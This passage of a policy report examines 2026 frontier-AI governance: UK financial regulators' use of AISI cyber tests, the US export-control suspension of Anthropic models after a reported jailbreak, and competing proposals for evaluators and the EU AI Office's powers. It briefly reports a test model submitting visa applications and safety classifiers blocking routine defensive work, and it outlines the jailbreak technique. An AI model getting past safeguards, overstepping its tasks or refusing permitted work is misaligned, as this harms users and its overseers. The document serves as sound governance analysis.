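Evidence on defence came mainly from companies. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. The FPC saw a danger in finding and fixing so many flaws, because somebody has to confirm each one, decide how serious it is, and write, test and install a fix without breaking anything else. If many banks rush to repair the same payment software,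 they could cause an outage even without an attack.

AISI could not test this part of the analysis. A model evaluation can measure how well a model finds a flaw, but judging what a hurried repair would do to the payment system requires knowledge of banks, their suppliers and the connections between them. The FPC used that knowledge to build three scenarios. In the best, defenders stay ahead of attackers but have to patch software continuously. In the middle one, large firms strengthen their defences, but trouble at a shared supplier or a telecoms company disrupts several of them at once. In the worst, attackers quickly obtain much better models, firms adapt too slowly, and the backlog of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply.

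The FPC expected that banks would have to patch much faster and more often in all three scenarios, which made the advice that followed fairly robust. A bank would have good reason to patch faster even if AISI's simulations exaggerated what a model could do against a defended network.

### What the authorities told firms

On 15 May, before the FPC published its analysis, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They wrote that current models could already do more in cyber work than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They said directors should understand the risks well enough to set the firm's strategy and oversee the staff who manage them. Directors should also fund this work, especially where the firm still runs old systems that suppliers no longer support, and consider whether the firm's insurance is adequate. Firms should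 know what outside software they depend on, repair flaws faster and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

The authorities turned a finding about models into questions about budgets, suppliers and recovery plans. Boards already discuss these subjects and supervisors know how to examine them, so directors do not need to understand an AISI evaluation.

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, provided more detailed advice. The group brought firms and public authorities together in May and issued guidance in June, with help from the NCSC. In July the Bank added a smaller forum. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes it as a place for systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures to share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury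 and the NCSC also take part.

The forum gives the authorities information that tests of models cannot provide, such as whether a bank's staff can keep up with the flaws that an AI tool reports. But a bank that describes an unfixed weakness there also reveals it to its supervisors. The Bank of England has promised that the articles it publishes from the forum add no regulatory expectations, but this is weaker than a restriction on how supervisors can use what banks tell them.

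On 2 September the FCA published observations from its own review of firms. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms told the FCA that newer models had made them better at finding and analysing flaws. The FCA also drew attention to "harness engineering", meaning the controls and processes around a model that make its output useful and safe.

By then Bailey had also raised the issue internationally as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies but cannot make binding rules for them. On 31 August, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Bailey had written to the G20 governments to warn that the risks of frontier AI would cross national borders. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes him as calling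 frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective". He wrote that it might alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, a phrase that also appears in the FPC's July report. The British analysis, which rested partly on AISI's tests, had probably shaped a warning to the G20 within two months.

The fullest advice came on 19 November, when the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on managing cyber risk in general and a set of "effective practices" on AI. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reports that the regulators considered the draft guidance most relevant to banks, building societies and insurers, but also advised payment companies, electronic money institutions and investment exchanges to follow it.

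Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) summarises these practices. Attackers with advanced AI can exploit a flaw within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months. Firms should therefore monitor for flaws continuously rather than at intervals, starting with internet-facing systems. Where possible, they should install patches automatically and without interrupting service. Boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not just that they are well designed.

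The regulators also warned firms against relying too heavily on AI for defence. Advanced models can give different answers when they assess the same system twice, so staff need to validate the results. Access to such a model "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence".

The authorities also plan to check how prepared the sector is. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with operational disruption. It is also updating CBEST, its programme of realistic security tests, to reflect what attackers can now do. It has scheduled a December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several incidents at once.

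In early December the regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography, because a different kind of AI advance had made the security of existing systems less certain (Business Quarter, *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks*, 2026). The deadlines for moving to new encryption stayed the same. The Bank raised the subject again at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council (Business Quarter, *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades*, 2026).

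### How far the advice binds

Almost none of the AI advice has legal force of its own. The clearest new obligations are about reporting, and the regulators settled them before the summer's work on frontier AI. According to the law firm BCLP, the regulators issued policy statements on 18 March 2026 that introduced a single set of rules for reporting serious operational incidents and firms' dependence on outside suppliers.

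| What the authorities issued in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Incident and supplier reporting regime, March (BCLP) | Binding: firms must report |
| Joint statement on frontier AI, May (FCA) | Introduces no new expectations |
| Observations on frontier AI and cyber resilience, September (Regulation Tomorrow) | No new rules, guidance or expectations |
| Draft cyber guidance, November (Shepherd) | Explains how existing rules apply and adds none; open for comment until 26 February 2027 |
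| Effective practices on AI, November (Financial News) | Non-binding, and outside both the regulators' formal expectations and the consultation |

A bank would still be unwise to ignore the advice, because the existing rules are broad. They require firms to keep their important services running through "severe but plausible" disruption. In his July letter, Bailey wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible. A bank whose recovery plans were good enough two years ago could therefore fall short of the same rule today.

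Lawyers who advise financial firms read the May statement this way. Baker McKenzie (2026) called it "a clear supervisory signal" of how the FCA expected firms to apply existing rules, and Ropes & Gray (2026) thought it gave a structured basis for assessing how prepared a firm was. The PRA could not fine a bank simply for disregarding the statement. But after a serious outage, PRA supervisors could ask the board what the bank had done about the statement, and a poor answer might help show that the bank had broken an older, binding rule.

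This resembles de facto regulation, except that the PRA and FCA have the power to make binding rules and have chosen not to use it. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules", and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looked like. Advice is also quicker to issue. The joint statement came out within weeks of AISI's April evaluation, whereas the consultation on the general cyber guidance will close about ten months after it. If METR's four-month doubling time held over those ten months, models would complete software tasks more than five times as long as they could in April.

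The disadvantage is that boards cannot be sure how much will satisfy their supervisors. A bank might spend heavily on continuous monitoring and still learn after an incident that its supervisors had expected more. BCLP observes that the regulators have not yet used their full powers over weak cyber security, and doubts that this restraint will last.

Some evidence suggests that firms have paid attention. In a survey by the Bank and FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64 percent chose finding and patching flaws. The survey cannot separate the effect of the regulators' advice from that of the news about Mythos, and firms may report more attention without having improved their security. The FCA received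 more reports of cyber incidents in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, though the totals do not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

The regulators' powers also do not extend to the source of the problem. The FPC acknowledged in July that the pace of repairs would depend partly on AI developers and software companies that it does not supervise. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the regulators can then set requirements for the services it provides to finance. Bailey expected the first designations within days of his letter. The Treasury could in principle designate an AI developer, but the regulators could then set requirements only for its services to financial firms and could not stop it from releasing a dangerous model to everyone else.

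### An informal link to AISI

The authorities acknowledge AISI more in some documents than in others. In July the FPC discussed AISI's results at length and reproduced one of its charts, and Bailey cited the GPT-5.5 evaluation in his letter. The trade body UK Finance (2026) then summarised the FPC's report for its members, including AISI's findings. But the May statement to firms, which bore most directly on what boards should do, referred them to the NCSC and the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group without mentioning AISI. The Bank does not list AISI among the participants in its information-sharing forum either.

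Bailey wrote that the May meeting of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group included AISI, while the FPC's account of the same meeting mentions only "firms, authorities and the NCSC". The FPC may have counted AISI among the authorities, but it did not record its presence separately.

The work seems to have been prompted by a company's announcement rather than an AISI finding, since Bailey dated the Bank's and PRA's focus on the subject to the release of Mythos. AISI then provided an independent measurement of what such models could do. Without it, the FPC would have had to rely more on the claims of companies that sell the models or the defences against them.

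Bailey told MPs that the Bank was "fortunate" to be able to draw on AISI's "guidance and expertise", which may suggest that the Bank has no right to this help. Neither the Bank nor AISI has described any legal duty on AISI to send findings to the banking regulators, or any duty on the regulators to respond to them. When Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, asked who led on this risk for financial services, Bailey said that regulators, government and the security authorities shared responsibility.

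The informal link worked in this case mostly because the Bank was ready to use it. The FPC has a statutory role in identifying and reducing risks to the financial system, and cyberattack was already among the risks that worried banks most. A finding that fitted no regulator's existing concerns might have received much less attention. The link also depends on AISI having findings to pass on. If the authorities had wanted an independent assessment of Mythos 5.1 in the weeks when Anthropic was withholding it, AISI could not have given them one.

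The arrangement spared AISI the conflict that worries opponents of giving it regulatory powers, because the developers supplied the models while the regulators made their demands of the banks. OpenAI had no reason to regret letting AISI test GPT-5.5 when the PRA then expected banks such as Barclays and Lloyds to patch their software faster. A regulator of frontier models would face this conflict, since it would be acting against the same companies that had provided the information.

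### What a regulator with fewer resources would lack

The financial authorities had unusual resources for using AISI's findings. The PRA and FCA raise their funding through levies and fees on the firms they supervise. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes the FPC's existing plans to track AI through a regular survey of firms, a consortium of outside experts and information from supervisors. The Bank can run stress tests, and it is working with the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, among others, on a simulated market in which AI agents manage investments. Large banks also have their own security teams, which can test a frontier model and explain the results.

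The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is much smaller but covers drugs, blood products and medical devices. In 2024 it started AI Airlock, a scheme for testing a few AI medical devices under supervision. That year the government set aside £10 million to build AI skills across Britain's regulators, less than a sixth of what AISI now receives annually.

If AISI found the faulty drug doses imagined earlier, the MHRA could act on part of the problem at once, because it already has the legal power to act against an unsafe device and an established way of alerting hospitals. But it would need staff who could judge whether AISI's questions resembled what doctors actually type. It would also have to find out which devices on the market used that model, and whether their makers had installed the update. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, but those reports arrive after something has gone wrong,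 and they may describe a fault in the device without identifying the model inside it.

The supplier reporting regime should give financial regulators at least some of this information before anything fails. AISI could lend staff to the MHRA to interpret a test, but it could not tell the regulator which products were affected. To find out, the MHRA would need device makers to declare the models they build on and update the declaration when a model changes.

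## The United States: a testing centre inside a department that can also restrict models

Neither AISI nor the banking regulators that use its findings can restrict an AI developer. In the United States, however, the Department of Commerce contains both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models with their developers' consent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict models through export controls. In June 2026 the department used those controls on two Anthropic models, and most of their users lost access for 18 days.

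### Two offices under one secretary

CAISI belongs to NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards and ran the face-recognition tests of 2019. An opinion article in The Blaze calls it "non-regulatory" and argues that it should have more enforcement authority. CAISI also cannot require companies to give it information. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that companies choose whether to grant access to their models, and do so under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. Most of the leading American developers still take part. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and counts more than 40 evaluations.

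The centre's name and purpose have changed with the government. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on national security risks and on protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no statute of its own to prevent such changes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

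The centre's leadership has been just as unsettled. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which PBS News says raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the centre does not publish its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is listening to them or influencing them.

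CAISI is also small. Rasser estimates that it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, less than half of what AISI now receives in a single year. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls CAISI "chronically underfunded". Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

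The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, has binding powers. Paubox describes it as the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence to supply controlled goods, software or technology to foreigners, and can penalise anyone who does so without one. This conduct power is limited to controlling what reaches foreign countries and people, and gives the bureau no general authority to decide which products are safe for Americans to use. The bureau and CAISI have separate staff and functions, but both ultimately answer to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick.

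### The order of 2 June

According to Bullock, Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In May, Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a security review of models before release, and compared it to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

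The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Rasser notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nevertheless saw the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards a more "custodial" approach.

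The order put other agencies, not CAISI, in charge of the new work. Bullock reports that the National Security Agency heads the voluntary programme, which evaluates models' offensive cyber abilities. The order also created a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws. Defense One (2026) reports that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse with support from four other bodies, and CAISI is not among them. CAISI kept its own agreements with developers, but another agency now ran some of the government's most sensitive testing.

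Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported on 12 June that the administration was relying on developers' cooperation and had set no formal requirements for them, but the Commerce Department imposed one that afternoon.

### From a reported weakness to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only days before. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has extra protections covering biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break those protections. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

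Around 11 June, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to jailbreak the models. Amazon sells its own AI models and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and about a day of urgent discussion followed.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company turned both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of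 this kind.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what had happened before the letter. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic and the company had refused to fix the problem. It adds that a Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". These accounts may partly describe the same conversations. Anthropic could have heard the warning,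 judged the technique harmless and declined to act, which officials might well have seen as a refusal.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive on 23 June. Meanwhile, senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, were negotiating with Lutnick and other officials. The officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

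The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and according to Rasser, public access to Fable 5 returned the same day. The University of Surrey's account dates the end of the controls to 1 July. Anthropic had trained new classifiers, programs that detect and block particular kinds of request, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that, by the company's figures, the classifiers would stop the technique 99.9 percent of the time. They would also interrupt harmless requests for help with coding and debugging more often, and security professionals were already complaining that Fable blocked routine defensive work.

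### What CAISI's testing contributed

CAISI contributed most clearly at the end, when, according to Anthropic, it stress-tested the new safeguards. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CAISI's results probably helped persuade officials to lift the controls, but neither Anthropic nor Lutnick said how much the test had mattered compared with two weeks of talks, or what test result would have kept the controls in place.

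CAISI may also have tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. It had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but Anthropic said in its statement only that the "US government" had tested the safeguards.

The most important test would have been a check of Amazon's claims before Lutnick sent his letter. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Rasser's reconstruction mentions CAISI making one, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had confirmed the claims. Officials needed to know whether the technique gave people an ability they could not get elsewhere. CAISI would have been well placed to find out by comparing Fable with other models on the same code. Anthropic made this comparison itself and found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, all already available, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also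 concluded that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

Sharing a department with the export-control office evidently did not guarantee CAISI a role in the decision. The process started with a company's report, which reached the government through the Treasury. If CAISI did check the report in time, the department could have made its case easier to defend by saying so.

The episode also risked making developers less willing to deal with CAISI, since a finding by its testers could now lead to a licence requirement from the same department. Nothing suggests that this happened in June. Anthropic let CAISI test the new safeguards, but it had little choice, because it needed the department's approval to get its product back. A developer under no such pressure might decide differently, and its reluctance would show in a withdrawn agreement or a model submitted late.

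### Did Commerce have the power?

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act and its "deemed export" rules, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if the person is inside the United States. It is unclear whether these rules cover a person who uses a model over the internet. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. The foreigner receives the answer but not the model's weights or code.

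Legion went further in its lawsuit, arguing that no existing statute could have authorised the directive. One possible basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a President restrict foreign transactions during an emergency. But the Act's Berman Amendment exempts informational materials, and Legion argued that this exemption protected access to the models. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central in February, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

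The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never decide in this case whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. The department could try again with another model, and the developer would have to choose between obeying the order and challenging it in court at its own expense. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasons for the controls. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight with the government would have come at a bad time.

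Unlike a ban, a licence requirement for foreigners formally left Americans free to use both models, and a company that already checked its customers' nationality might have kept serving them. The department's power to stop a release in June therefore depended partly on how the company ran its service.

### Acting without a settled procedure

The main argument for what Commerce did is its speed. Officials heard a claim that anyone might soon be able to use a very capable model for cyberattacks, and they acted within about a day. If the claim had been right, attackers could have used the model throughout a month of careful testing. The new classifiers also suggest that pressure can get a developer to fix a weakness, even one it considers minor.

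But officials had no agreed way to check the claim, and no rule on how serious a weakness had to be to justify action. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Officials did not have to explain publicly why this weakness was different. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article published midway through the shutdown, did not take up who was right but complained that the country had "no neutral way to settle it".

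They also had few options between doing nothing and a measure that, in practice, shut the models down. They could have asked for a patch within a week or closer monitoring of cyber requests, but no procedure set out such steps or when a stronger measure would follow. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases if it is part of a transparent statutory process with a technical basis.

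### Who would test, set the rules and stop a release

Several plans for such a process followed, and they divide the work differently. One framework that appeared in June would have required a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this framework, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would gain a power to collect information but remain a monitoring body. With 30 staff, however, it might often miss the deadline, and the requirement would then achieve little.

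The table compares five later proposals.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the rules | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | A new standards body, up to 30 days before release | The same body | Nobody at first; later, developers would have to take part in order to release in the US |
| Council on Foreign Relations, July | Evaluators separate from those who write the specifications | A separate function with no industry money | None of its three functions includes this power |
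| Rasser, July | A new agency that builds on CAISI, with accredited outside evaluators | Congress, in a statute that the agency applies | The agency, by temporary orders that courts can review |
| Federation of American Scientists, September | Accredited private auditors | A federal clearinghouse, but only for the auditors | Nobody |
| Cantwell, October | Independent auditors and government experts | NIST | No release until an independent audit confirms that the model meets the standards |

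Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published the first of these plans on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms pay for. FINRA writes rules for those firms, inspects them and disciplines violators, under the supervision of a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would take part voluntarily until the process was shown to work. After that, they would have to take part, though not necessarily pass, before releasing a model in the United States. A body that copied FINRA fully would also both monitor and regulate AI companies, and those companies would fund it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body of this kind, which Bessent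 had helped to develop.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that such a body could be reasonable, but doubt that the public would trust it if companies paid for their own examinations. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. A majority of FINRA's board must come from outside the industry, yet the article notes concerns that even these members can drift from public priorities. Unlike FINRA, an AI version could produce findings that are national security secrets, and its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies.

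The article therefore proposes separating three functions in both structure and funding. The first is defining "safe" and "tested", and the people who do this would take no money from AI companies. The second is providing shared testing tools, which those companies would pay for, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that maintains common benchmarks. The third is evaluation. This separation would prevent a developer from influencing a standard by paying for it, and the shared tools would let evaluators compare results. But none of the three functions includes acting on a bad result, which even a fully independent evaluator would need somebody else to do.

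Rasser argues that creating an evaluator and giving someone authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress should solve both. Rasser's proposal, however, would give both roles to one agency. The agency would review models for 30 days before release, largely while developers ran their own tests. If someone reported an acute threat, as Amazon did in June, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to give the company a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Remedies would range from a patch to emergency restrictions, with narrower access and extra logging in between.

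Rasser's plan is the only one of the five with a detailed procedure for a weakness found after release, as happened in June. Fable 5 had already been through weeks of testing, so the review in Hassabis's plan might not have caught the weakness either. Critics of Rasser's plan doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already held. This reply is convincing for a jailbreak that testers can repeat in an afternoon, but less so for a claim that a model has deceived its overseers.

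Combining the two jobs would still give developers a reason to tell the agency's testers less. Rasser focuses instead on the danger that industry or politicians might capture the agency, and would protect it with staggered fixed terms for its leaders, public findings, public funding and periodic reauthorisation by Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter* on the President's power to dismiss agency leaders, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Fixed terms may therefore offer little protection if the President can end them early.

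The Federation of American Scientists would therefore leave the testing to private auditors and have the government oversee them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them to companies, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Developers could choose whether to join and pay fees into the system, so one that feared a damning audit could stay out. The clearinghouse would regulate auditing firms but not AI, and a developer could still release a model after a damning audit unless some other law prevented it.

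Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, has outlined such a law. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that federal experts at NIST would write enforceable safety standards, and no developer could release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Testing would continue after release. Auditors would have great influence, since they could keep a model off the market by withholding a favourable report. The framework would work better with the clearinghouse, which would stop developers from shopping for an easy audit.

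Cantwell's plan would also change NIST, which would become a rule-maker if its standards became binding. CAISI would then be testing models in the same agency that writes the rules. That might improve the rules but make developers less candid.

### The Joint Commitment

The White House adopted none of these plans. Instead, at the end of September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment's four points. Companies would adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and would give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee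 of each company's board would review its progress. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers set off the June episode.

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was only a start. A federal law seemed unlikely when the companies signed. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

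Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected to the whole approach and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

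Professional auditors had a narrower complaint. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor made a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which called for rules to protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both auditors would benefit from stricter rules (Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits), but they are probably right, because each company hires its own auditor under the accord. The Federation of American Scientists had criticised a very similar arrangement days before the signing.

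### The task force and its deadlines

The White House gave the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

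The task force is also creating a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but they did not announce a legal duty to report or a penalty for failing to do so. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was assigned to build the system. He had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during a dispute over military use of its models, so Anthropic, at least, might hesitate to report its failures voluntarily.

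On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

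All of this remains voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone had completed an audit of its models. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February, less than two weeks after the last of those deadlines.

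## The European AI Office: monitoring and enforcement in one body

The Joint Commitment is voluntary, but signatories that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must also obey the AI Act. The AI Office both monitors those models and enforces the Act against their developers. It can demand documents, test a model, and order changes or a recall. The Office is the main counter-example to the idea that monitoring and regulation need separate institutions, though it has held these powers only since August 2026.

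Legally, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the Office is treated as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Office's staff therefore investigate, but the Commission formally decides on any fine.

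### The powers and when they began

Developers' duties under that chapter began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Article 111 gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before the duties began.

| Power over general-purpose models | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether developers comply with the Act and with approved codes of practice | 89 | 2 August 2026 |
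| Demand documents and information | 91 | 2 August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | 2 August 2026 |
| Require compliance, safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | 2 August 2026 |
| Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| Order urgent interim measures | 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | 10 August 2026 |

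An investigation would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. The Office can ask for the documentation that the Act already obliges developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Its request must set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from such models, without first finding the developer's information inadequate.

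*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to follow the rules, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores one. A developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

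Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can act sooner in an emergency. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Officials in Washington had no such procedure when they acted against Anthropic in June. A developer might still challenge an interim order in court, because Articles 88 to 94 of the Act do not provide for interim measures and the Commission added them itself in a procedural regulation.

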